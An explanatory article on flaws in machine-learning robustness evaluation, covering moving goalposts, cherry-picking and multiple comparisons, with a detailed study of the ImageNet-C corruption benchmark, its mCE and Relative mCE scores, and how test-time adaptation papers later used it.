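# Pitfalls in robustness evaluation: moving goalposts, cherry-picked results and fixed benchmark protocols

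## What robustness tests measure and how their results can be inflated

In machine learning, robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when its inputs are degraded, shifted or chosen by an attacker. For example, a camera may deliver a blurred picture, a user may mistype a question, or a fraudster may alter a document so that a program misreads it. A robustness test makes changes like these to a set of test inputs and counts how many the system still handles correctly. The tester decides which changes to make, how strong to make them and what counts as correct. These decisions can change the result by more than the difference between the systems being compared.

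### An image classifier and a language model

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. ResNet-50, a widely used neural network from 2015, picks one of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reports that ResNet-50 mislabels 23.9 percent of unaltered test photographs. Its *clean accuracy*, the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly, is therefore 76.1 percent. It makes more mistakes when the same photographs contain *corruptions*, which are changes that no attacker designed, such as fog, sensor noise or motion blur. Test designers apply each corruption at fixed, numbered strengths, called *severity levels*, so that others can repeat the test. A person can usually still tell what the picture shows, so the additional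 mistakes count against the classifier.

Typing errors and stray spaces can lower a language model's accuracy, much as fog in an image can lower a classifier's. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made such changes to the questions of eight public benchmarks. Human annotators and a language model checked samples of the altered questions and found that the question kept all the crucial information in 99.8 percent of the cases they judged. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful word-level change, such as a typo or a split word, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, both from 2025. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the models in 63 percent of cases, which makes it harder to rely on such benchmarks to rank models.

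Unlike attackers, nobody in that study was trying to make the models fail. A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to comply with a request it is meant to refuse. *Prompt injection* hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task.

### Average case and worst case

Write f for the classifier, x for a test image with correct label y, and C for a set of corruptions. Then

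average-case robustness = average over all c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

where P is the share of test images for which the statement in brackets holds. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the average as an expectation in which each corruption counts according to how often it occurs in the real world. Nobody knows those frequencies well. In practice Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, simply average accuracy over corruption types and severities.

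Worst-case robustness replaces the average with a demand that the classifier survive everything. If Δ is the set of allowed changes, then

robust accuracy = P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ )

Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if no allowed change to it produces a wrong label. It can be far lower than average-case accuracy on the same set of changes. Suppose a classifier labels 100 clean images correctly, and each of ten corruptions makes it fail on a different five. Its average-case accuracy is 95 percent, but its worst-case accuracy is 50 percent because half the images fail under one of the corruptions.

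Language models can show a wide gap of this sort without an attacker. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023, scored 9.38 percent with the worst of several prompts and about 55 percent with the best.

A worst case can be computed only after a *threat model* defines what belongs in Δ. The threat model states what attackers know, what they may change and what resources they may use. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For images, the threat model usually includes a *perturbation budget*, the largest change it allows. A common budget for small images lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Text has no equally natural unit of change,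 which is one reason language-model attacks are harder to compare.

Evaluators can estimate an average from a few hundred or a few thousand random draws, but they cannot estimate a worst case this way. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the failure, yet an attacker needs to find it only once.

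### Why a failed attack proves little

Since checking every allowed change is out of reach for most networks, evaluators search for a harmful one. An attack is such a search. For each image x it returns one altered image a(x) within the budget, and the evaluator counts how often the classifier still gets the label right:

accuracy under attack = P( f(a(x)) = y ) ≥ robust accuracy

The inequality holds because an image that survives every allowed change also survives the one the attack picked, while the reverse need not be true. If an attack breaks 300 out of 1,000 images, robust accuracy is at most 70 percent. The other 700 may include images that no allowed change can break and images with a weakness that the search missed, and the count does not distinguish them.

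This error differs from ordinary sampling error, which raises a score as often as it lowers it and shrinks as test images are added. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) points out that measuring risk against any one attack biases the result in the system's favour. Only a better search for adversarial inputs reduces this bias, not more test images. The paper calls the gap between the true risk and the measured risk "obscurity". A defence can increase obscurity without removing a single weakness, for instance by scrambling the gradients (the slopes used to work out which way to push each pixel). For this reason, Carlini and colleagues ask for *adaptive attacks*, which the evaluator designs against the specific defence under test.

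How an evaluator combines attacks also affects the measured robustness. If two attacks each break a different 30 of 100 images, testing with either one alone gives a robust accuracy of 70 percent, but an attacker who can use both lowers it to 40 percent. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result across attacks for each image, then averaging over all images. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no allowed change can alter the label, but according to Croce and colleagues, they often underestimate it by a wide margin.

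Robustness tests of language models usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of attack goals that the attacker is judged to have achieved. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) treats one minus this rate as an estimate of robustness relative to a fixed set of attacks and a fixed protocol. The rate may therefore be low because the model is robust or because the attacks were weak.

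### What the evaluator is free to choose

The evaluator chooses the test conditions (perhaps blur and noise, but not fog) and their severity. All systems may look alike under mild corruptions and fail under severe ones, so the range of severities affects how large an improvement appears. In a worst-case test, the evaluator also chooses the attack and the number of attempts. An attack that succeeds on 5 percent of independent attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20, so a table can report either figure as the success rate for the same model and attack.

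With text, a *judge* also has to decide whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), one attack on the model Llama 2 scores 88, 60 or 8 percent depending on the judge.

Results also depend on the choice of metric. Suppose classifier A's accuracy falls from 80 percent on clean images to 60 percent on corrupted ones, while classifier B's falls from 65 to 52. A is more accurate on corrupted images, but B loses fewer points and has the higher ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) defines its robustness score as this ratio. All these metrics are defensible, so an author who has not committed to one beforehand can call either classifier more robust.

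Tuning data are easier to overlook. Developers choose a method's settings, such as the length of training, by comparing scores on some data. If they use the test data or very similar data, the final score partly reflects how well they fitted the settings to the test. Finally, they choose which results to publish.

### Moving goalposts, cherry-picking and post-hoc choice

*Moving goalposts* means changing the test or the definition of success between results that are later compared. Each result may be complete and correct on its own terms. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical parallel. No one would accept that a new treatment is better because more patients survive two years on it than survive three years on the old one.

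*Cherry-picking* means publishing the favourable results out of a larger set that the researchers measured, or could have measured. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, using the public archive they maintain of time series (heartbeats, for example) for testing classification methods. They deliberately weakened a standard method by discarding the first quarter of every series, then wrote a mock report on 20 of the archive's 85 data sets. The weakened method beat the original on all 20, and the reported numbers were all accurate. Across all 85 data sets, however, it reduced the error by at least one percentage point on only 19 and drew or lost on the other 66, in one case losing by 23 points.

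In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 data sets and counted how many methods could come first if an author reported only four of the sets, a common number in forecasting papers. Six of the 13 methods (46 percent) could come first, and 77 percent could reach the top three. There are 715 ways to choose four data sets from 13, and a larger pool offers more. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) finds that false reporting becomes easier as the number of available data sets grows.

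*Post-hoc choice* means choosing a test condition, setting or metric after seeing the results. It can happen even when every result is reported. For example, a team might publish its scores on all 15 corruptions but choose to headline the median instead of the mean after seeing that its method leads on the median. A single team can do this in a single study, without any earlier result to compare against.

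Researchers can commit these faults in good faith. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, attribute such behaviour to ambiguity about the right analysis and the desire to find a result. In their simulations of experiments with no real effect, leaving four ordinary choices open (which outcome to analyse, when to stop collecting data, whether to adjust for gender, and which conditions to report) raised the rate of false findings from 5 percent to 61 percent. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that even a researcher who runs only one analysis has the same problem if different data would have led to a different analysis.

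Their argument also applies to robustness tests. Suppose a team's method does badly on snow. The team looks at the images, notices that heavy snow hides the object completely, and drops the condition. That is a good reason to drop it, but the team probably wouldn't have looked at the images if the method had done well.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a method has no effect, and a statistical test wrongly reports an improvement in 5 percent of comparisons. The probability that k independent comparisons all avoid this error is 0.95^k, so the probability of at least one false improvement is 1 − 0.95^k. *Using multiple outcomes in intervention studies* (Bishop, Lakens and Sainani, 2023) gives this probability as 0.265 for a clinical trial with six outcomes.

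With 15 independent comparisons, the probability of at least one false win is 1 − 0.95^15 = 0.54, and with 75 it is 0.98. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built partly to prevent moving goalposts and cherry-picking, has 15 corruption types at five severity levels each, which allows 75 comparisons. Over 75 independent comparisons, a worthless method would average 3.75 false wins and have a 0.52 chance of at least four, enough to fill a small table.

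Real test conditions are not independent. Laugros and colleagues trained networks on one corruption, tested them on another, and found that training on one kind of noise also protects against other kinds. Blurs, noises, pixelation and JPEG compression also overlap considerably, and five severities of the same fog presumably overlap even more. The table gives the probability of at least one false improvement when the test statistics are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation.

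| Correlation between comparisons | 15 comparisons | 75 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Correlation between conditions makes a worthless method less likely to get any false wins, but the expected number stays at 3.75 out of 75, so the false wins come in bunches. At a correlation of 0.8, a worthless method that gets any false wins gets about 14 on average. A reader who sees improvements on 14 conditions will naturally count them as 14 separate confirmations, when they may all reflect the same chance result.

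The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 5 percent by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.33 percent for 15. This is too strict when conditions overlap, and Bishop and colleagues describe a way to divide by an effective number of comparisons instead:

M = 1 + (N − 1)(1 − V/N)

N is the number of comparisons, and V is the variance of the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix. V ranges from 0 when the comparisons are unrelated to N when they are identical. Fifteen comparisons with correlation 0.8 count as about six, which raises the threshold to 0.83 percent. Judging by the probabilities in the table, this threshold is still too strict.

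Chance is only part of the problem. On a test set of 50,000 images, the standard error of an accuracy score is at most 0.22 percentage points, so many differences between classifiers are real. A method can improve accuracy on noisy images and reduce it on foggy ones. The 20 wins in the mock report by Dau and colleagues were reproducible, so repeating the experiments would have confirmed them. Only the results on the other 65 data sets showed that the wins were cherry-picked.

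### What a fixed protocol fixes

A *fixed protocol* is a public rule that sets the test data, conditions, strengths, scoring and reporting in advance. Using the same images at the same severities keeps the test from changing between papers. Requiring researchers to report every condition prevents them from picking only the favorable ones, and prescribing the metric prevents them from choosing one after seeing the scores. If the protocol also makes one average the official result, there is only one chance of a false win instead of 75.

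Fixed benchmark protocols still leave some choices open. Most prescribe a *static test*, in which the designers chose the inputs before anyone built or examined the system under test. Developers who know the inputs can tune their systems to them. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers to state clearly whether they did so. Worst-case tests are hard to standardize because an adaptive attack has to change with each defence. Croce and colleagues therefore run a standard set of attacks on every model and invite outsiders to submit stronger ones.

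Rules about which data sets to test on also need to be enforced. From about 2006 to 2011, researchers who wanted access to the time-series archive of Dau and colleagues had to pledge informally to test on all of its data sets. Some tested on only a subset anyway, and the archivists suspect that a few of them avoided citing the archive so that nobody would notice.

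## ImageNet-C: a benchmark built to prevent moving goalposts and cherry-picking

ImageNet-C is a collection of artificially degraded photographs for testing image classifiers, published with rules for training, testing and scoring. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote in 2019 that they hoped it would "prevent methodological problems such as moving goal posts and result cherry picking". Until then, researchers studying blur or noise usually made their own degraded images and chose their own degradation strengths and scoring methods.

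### The scattered studies before it

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with five distortions: blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of compression. The noise had standard deviations from 10 to 100. Their next study, *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), compared networks with people. It used only noise and blur, tested ten breeds of dog instead of 1,000 categories, and ran the noise from 40 to 200. They used stronger noise because people in preliminary tests still did well at 100, but as a result of these changes, the noise results in the two papers come from different tests.

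Other groups' tests differed even more. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, tested only blur, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) tested two kinds of blur, Gaussian noise and a combination of them. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, used 16 everyday categories and degraded the pictures by removing colour, lowering contrast, adding noise or warping them.

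Rather than choosing a fixed noise strength, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, raised the noise in steps of 5 percentage points until Google's image-labelling service returned completely different labels. This took an average noise density of 14.25 percent over 100 ImageNet pictures, and the other studies have no equivalent to this headline figure.

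Choices like these can determine a study's conclusions. Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned a network (trained it further) on a mix of sharp and out-of-focus pictures. Its accuracy rose from 69.0 to 80.8 percent under camera shake but fell from 83.3 to 80.7 percent under horizontal motion blur. Someone who tested only one of these blurs could conclude either that training on one type of blur helps with another or that it doesn't, depending on which they tested.

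The same thing happens between noise and blur. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, fine-tuned a network on noisy images from Caltech256, a collection of pictures of everyday objects. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score on noisy images rose from 0.34 to 0.54, while its score on blurred images fell from 0.20 to 0.19. Both groups published the unfavourable result along with the favourable one, but no shared rule required them to.

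The closest predecessor to ImageNet-C was *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), which released more than two million pictures of traffic signs, with conditions such as rain, haze and a dirty lens at five numbered levels. It reported accuracy for 12 conditions at every level. The dataset covers only 14 types of sign, so it could not serve as a general test of image classifiers.

### The dataset and its rules

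Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, which can appear in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, the stray coloured dots that bit errors can cause.
- **Blur:** a lens out of focus, frosted glass, a fast-moving camera, and a camera moving rapidly toward the object.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
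- **Digital:** changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied each of the 15 corruption types at five severity levels to ImageNet's validation images, the 50,000 labelled photographs on which researchers usually report accuracy. This produced 75 test conditions and 3.75 million images in total.

ImageNet-C fixes the pictures and their severities to prevent moving goalposts. This works best if everyone uses the same files, because some corruptions are partly random. For example, each picture in the fog condition has its own fog cloud, so a researcher who regenerated the clouds would be running a slightly different test. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich say in the notes to their code that they strongly prefer the published files.

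To prevent cherry-picking, the protocol combines all 75 conditions into one score, so an author cannot leave out a corruption such as snow or test only the mild levels. It also prescribes the formulas, but there are two, so authors can still choose between them after seeing their results.

The training rule is meant to stop developers from fitting their systems to the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich want to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it wasn't trained on, and they point out that people can easily handle a new Instagram filter. If a network were trained on the 15 test corruptions, its score would overstate its robustness to others.

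Hendrycks and Dietterich relaxed this rule between versions of their paper. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) says that networks should not be trained on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version only discourages this and asks for disclosure, so readers can at least tell which networks were trained on the test corruptions. Both versions allow any other training set, and the later one explicitly permits the usual cropping and mirroring, as well as other distortions such as uniform noise.

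Developers still need something to tune their settings on, so Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, one for each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation. A developer can compare settings on these and run the 15 test corruptions only at the end, so that the test scores don't influence the choice of settings.

### How the score works

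Let E(f, c, s) be the share of pictures that classifier f mislabels under corruption c at severity s. The *Corruption Error* adds up the errors over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

CE(f, c) = [ E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5) ] / [ E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5) ]

The *mean Corruption Error*, or mCE, is the average over the 15 types:

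mCE(f) = (1/15) × [ CE(f, Gaussian noise) + … + CE(f, JPEG) ]

Researchers multiply both by 100, so AlexNet always scores 100, and lower scores are better. A classifier that scores 66 on fog mislabels about 54 percent of foggy pictures, not 66 percent, because the score is a percentage of AlexNet's error rate, which is 81.9 percent on fog.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for differences in difficulty between corruptions. Fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does, and AlexNet's error is 81.9 percent on fog but 56.5 percent on brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline will do, even an imaginary classifier that is always wrong, which would make the mCE a plain average of errors.

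However, the baseline affects how much each corruption counts. Suppose a new method makes five fewer mistakes per 100 pictures. This lowers the Corruption Error by 8.8 points on brightness but by only 5.4 on impulse noise, where AlexNet mislabels 92.3 percent of pictures. With the imaginary baseline, the reduction would be 5 points in both cases. A different baseline could therefore reverse the ranking of two classifiers with similar scores.

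The mCE rewards a classifier that was simply more accurate to begin with. To measure how much performance declines, Hendrycks and Dietterich first subtract each network's error on clean pictures, E(f, clean). Their printed formula is ambiguous about where the subtraction applies, but the published figures fit only if it happens at every severity:

Relative CE(f, c) = [ sum over s of ( E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean) ) ] / [ sum over s of ( E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean) ) ]

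The average over the 15 corruption types is the *Relative mCE*. The table gives AlexNet's average error for each corruption, followed by the scores of the compact network SqueezeNet and of ResNet-50.

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | SqueezeNet CE | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 107 | 80 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 106 | 82 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 105 | 83 | 107 |
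| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 100 | 75 | 97 |
| Frosted glass blur | 82.6 | 103 | 89 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 101 | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 100 | 80 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 101 | 78 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 103 | 75 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 97 | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 97 | 57 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 98 | 71 | 89 |
| Elastic stretching | 64.6 | 106 | 85 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 109 | 77 | 111 |
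| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 134 | 77 | 132 |
| **Average** | 78.9 | 104.4 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

### SqueezeNet: three wins out of fifteen

SqueezeNet beats AlexNet on fog (97), brightness (97) and contrast (98), and has a slightly lower error on clean images, 41.8 percent against 43.5. A paper that reported only these four results could present SqueezeNet as more accurate and more robust than AlexNet, and every number would be correct. But SqueezeNet is less robust over all 15 corruptions, where it ties on two, loses on ten and has an mCE of 104.4.

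SqueezeNet averages 99.5 on the four weather corruptions, so a study of bad weather, which is a natural subject, would put it narrowly ahead of AlexNet's 100. An author could add contrast and three of the blurs (defocus, zoom and motion) to report eight corruptions, more than half the benchmark, and SqueezeNet would still average 99.6. On the rounded figures, it comes out ahead in 37 of the 455 possible sets of three corruptions.

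SqueezeNet's worst result is on JPEG compression, where it scores 134. That corruption accounts for about half of its deficit relative to AlexNet. Without it, SqueezeNet's mCE would be about 102.4, still worse than AlexNet's.

### ResNet-50: the verdict depends on the metric

ResNet-50 beats AlexNet on all 15 corruptions, with an mCE of 76.7, but it does worse than AlexNet on Relative mCE, with 105.0. Both scores come from the same images and predictions.

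Gaussian noise shows how this happens. AlexNet's error rises 45.1 points, from 43.5 percent on clean pictures to 88.6 percent on noisy ones. ResNet-50's rises 47.0 points, from 23.9 to about 70.9 percent. ResNet-50 makes far fewer mistakes on noisy pictures, but its error increases slightly more. Its Relative Corruption Error is therefore 47.0 divided by 45.1, or 104 percent.

Which metric to use depends on the purpose. The mCE is the better guide for choosing a classifier for a camera in the rain, where the goal is to make the fewest mistakes. Testing whether a new design makes networks less sensitive to rain requires separating that sensitivity from general accuracy, which the Relative mCE is meant to do.

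The Relative mCE also has a weakness, because it favours classifiers with little accuracy to lose. A program that gave every picture the same label would be wrong almost all the time, with or without fog, and would get a Relative mCE of zero.

Using the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy, as Laugros and colleagues do, reverses the conclusion again. Based on the average errors in the table, AlexNet keeps about 37 percent of its clean accuracy under corruption and ResNet-50 keeps about 51 percent, so ResNet-50 is clearly more robust by this measure.

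The Relative mCE also depends on which corruptions are included. ResNet-50 does worst on elastic stretching (146) and JPEG compression (132). AlexNet loses only 21 and 17 points on these two, and dividing by such small numbers magnifies any difference. Without them, ResNet-50's Relative mCE would be 99.8, almost the same as AlexNet's 100. An author who could choose both the metric and the corruptions could therefore argue that ResNet-50 is more robust than AlexNet, less robust or equally robust. The protocol fixes the corruptions but lets authors choose which of the two scores to emphasize.

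### Most of the progress followed from accuracy

Measured by mCE, image classifiers became steadily more robust between AlexNet in 2012 and ResNet in 2015. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that gains in clean accuracy mostly explain this improvement, and that robustness in itself barely changed. Their results for the older networks and some newer, larger ones are as follows.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
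|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell by 19.6 points and average error on corrupted pictures fell by about 17.9. We would expect about the same improvement on corrupted pictures if ResNet-50 were better than AlexNet at recognizing objects but no better at handling corruption. Across the first seven networks in the table, the correlation between clean error and mCE is 0.93.

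This reading assumes that a more accurate network should lose as many points to corruption as a less accurate one. If we instead expect it to lose the same proportion of its accuracy, ResNet-50 did make progress. Accuracy also doesn't explain everything in the table, since ResNet-18 makes more mistakes than VGG-19 on clean images but has a lower mCE.

The newer networks depart further from the pattern. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 but does better on both robustness scores. DenseNets and ResNeXts combine information from different parts of the network more extensively than ResNets do, and their larger versions gain more in robustness than in accuracy. The finding that robustness merely followed accuracy therefore applies to the networks from AlexNet to ResNet, not to networks in general.

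Hendrycks and Dietterich also used the benchmark to test proposed remedies, and two of the failures show why a broad test is useful. In one experiment, they ran a noise-removal program on every picture before classification. This made ResNet-50 more robust to noise, which would have counted as a success in a study of noise alone. But the mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1, apparently because the program smoothed away fine detail in other pictures.

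The other failure was stability training, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for a clean picture and a noisy copy. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, tested it on JPEG compression, shrunken thumbnails and slightly cropped pictures, and reported that it made networks more robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried nine combinations of settings, and all had a worse mCE than the ordinary ResNet-50. They found no benefit even on types of noise the network had not seen in training.

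The original results may still be right, since Hendrycks and Dietterich trained with uniform noise, while Zheng and colleagues used Gaussian noise and searched a wider range of settings. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, judged the method favourably, again on ImageNet but with their own selection of distortions. They compared it with data augmentation (adding distorted pictures to the training data) as well as an ordinary network. It is hard to tell whether these studies disagree about the method or only tested different things, and a common benchmark should prevent this kind of confusion.

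### What the design left open

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their 15 corruptions as common but do not estimate how often each occurs, and the mCE weights every type equally. Three of the 15 are forms of noise, so noise makes up a fifth of the score however often cameras encounter it. The main set omits rain, haze, shadows and dirty lenses, which Temel and colleagues included. Giving the four groups equal weight would hardly change the worked examples (SqueezeNet's mCE would be 104.6 and ResNet-50's Relative mCE 105.1). Leaving types out matters more, as ResNet-50's tie without elastic stretching and JPEG compression shows.

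Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severity levels as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing", but give no rule for how they set the five strengths, so level 3 fog need not be as hard as level 3 snow. The numbered levels in the traffic-sign dataset had the same limitation. There, transmission errors at level 1 reduced the accuracy of every method by at least 30 percent, while darkening at level 5 reduced it by a few percent at most.

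The strength of corruptions can also change which ones look harmful. In 2016 Dodge and Karam concluded that networks, including a version of AlexNet, were sensitive to blur but resilient to reduced contrast. On ImageNet-C, however, AlexNet has a higher error on contrast than on any of the four blurs, most likely because the two studies used different strengths.

One way to calibrate severity is to test people on the same images. Geirhos and colleagues did this in their noise experiment. The same level of noise reduced one network's accuracy from 89.9 to 44.0 percent and people's from 80.5 to 75.1 percent. Hendrycks and Dietterich call the classifiers in their study "decidedly subhuman" but report no human scores on ImageNet-C, so it is unclear how much of the error at the highest severities any classifier could avoid.

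Hendrycks and Dietterich also provide versions with smaller images for quicker experiments, including CIFAR-10-C, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. A method that does well on CIFAR-10-C may not do well on ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2018 paper warned that results on images of that size do not predict robustness on larger ones, but the 2019 version omits the warning.

Finally, the protocol relies on researchers to follow it. The test images and their labels are public, so a team could train on them, and only the team knows whether its disclosure is complete. Hendrycks and Dietterich later added a leaderboard to their code repository and invited researchers to submit better results as proposed edits. Their notes describe no procedure for re-running the submitted models.

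The leaderboard does limit authors' choices further by accepting only ResNet-50 networks trained on the standard ImageNet data. Otherwise an author could lower the mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 just by switching to an ordinary ResNeXt-101. But two teams can train the same architecture and get different starting points. According to the notes, one entry with an mCE of 74.3 started from a ResNet-50 at 80.6, so the method gained 6.3 points over its own baseline but 2.4 over the official one.

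The line between permitted and discouraged training is also hard to draw. The protocol allows training on uniform noise but not Gaussian noise, although Laugros and colleagues found that training on one kind of noise helps with others. Two of the four tuning corruptions, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, are closely related to corruptions in the test. The protocol does not define how similar is too similar, so a developer can follow it and still train or tune on corruptions very close to those in the test.

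## How ImageNet-C was used, fitted to and outgrown

ImageNet-C became the standard test of how well image classifiers work on corrupted images. Within two years, researchers had found a way to raise scores during testing, and had shown that some of the best results came from training on corruptions similar to those in the test. Many recent papers report results on a fifth of ImageNet-C's conditions or fewer.

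### Letting the classifier adapt to the test

The protocol's rules concern training, but a classifier can also change during testing. *Test-time adaptation* updates it on the test pictures without using their labels. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, argue that this is realistic in many settings. A car in a sandstorm receives a long stream of pictures with the same degradation, so its classifier could adapt to it, whereas in the usual test the classifier handles each picture separately.

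Their method changes only how a network rescales its internal signals. Most image networks of the time did this with a mean and a variance measured on the training data, which no longer fit when every picture is foggy. Schneider and colleagues mix the training mean μ_s with the mean μ_t of n test pictures, and treat the variance in the same way:

μ = N/(N + n) × μ_s + n/(N + n) × μ_t

A larger N gives the training data more weight. When ResNet-50 adapts to all 50,000 images of a condition, its mCE falls from 76.7 to 62.2, the score that Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for an unadapted ResNeXt-101. Its mCE falls to 65.0 with batches of eight images and to 71.4 with a single image. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reported a similar improvement in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, with accuracy rising from 39.2 to 48.7 percent.

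A paper that compared its own adapted score with someone else's unadapted one would be moving the goalposts. Schneider and colleagues avoid this by reporting scores without adaptation, with adaptation on eight images and with full adaptation, and they ask others to report adapted scores alongside unadapted ones. The gain from adaptation also depends on the network. Adaptation made almost no difference to a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images (51.7 before, 51.6 after), and it made a larger version worse.

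### Reporting one severity in five

Schneider and colleagues used all 75 conditions, but many later adaptation papers use only the 15 at severity 5. *Conformal Uncertainty Indicator for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) and *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) both do so for all their results, and the latter cites earlier work as the reason. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025) includes a test that presents the 15 corruptions one after another at severity 5, so the classifier has to keep adapting as the corruptions change from noise to blur and then to bad weather.

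Some papers also use fewer pictures. *Not Every Correction Helps* (2026) follows what it calls established protocols, with severity 5 as the default and 5,000 of the 50,000 pictures per corruption. One pass therefore covers 75,000 pictures, or 2 percent of ImageNet-C. *FOZO* (2026) uses 5,000 per corruption in its continual test to imitate a system with limited resources. *IMSE* (2026) uses all 50,000 at severity 5 in its main test and 5,000 in a continual one, but adds a run in which severity climbs from 1 to 5 and back down. The smaller subset comes from RobustBench, so authors aren't picking their own pictures, but it raises the largest possible standard error of the accuracy on each corruption from 0.22 to 0.71 percentage points.

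Researchers usually make these choices so that they can compare their results with earlier papers, which is the reason Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) give for their own set-up in *Tempora*. The reason is fair, since a convention that everyone follows is a kind of fixed protocol, and there is no sign that these authors chose severity 5 after seeing their results. But "accuracy on ImageNet-C" now has two meanings. Sreeram and colleagues give ResNet-50's accuracy as 18 percent, which is its accuracy at severity 5, while Schneider and colleagues give 39.2 percent over all severities.

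Severity 5 is also where adaptation helps most. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested adaptation under all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version. The table gives their results for TENT, a popular method that adjusts the rescaling and also pushes the network towards more confident answers.

| Severity | Accuracy without adaptation (%) | Accuracy with TENT (%) | Gain (points) |
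|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90 | 90.87 | 3.97 |
| 2 | 81.34 | 89.12 | 7.78 |
| 3 | 74.92 | 87.55 | 12.63 |
| 4 | 67.64 | 84.79 | 17.15 |
| 5 | 56.49 | 81.42 | 24.93 |
| **All** | 73.46 | 86.75 | 13.29 |

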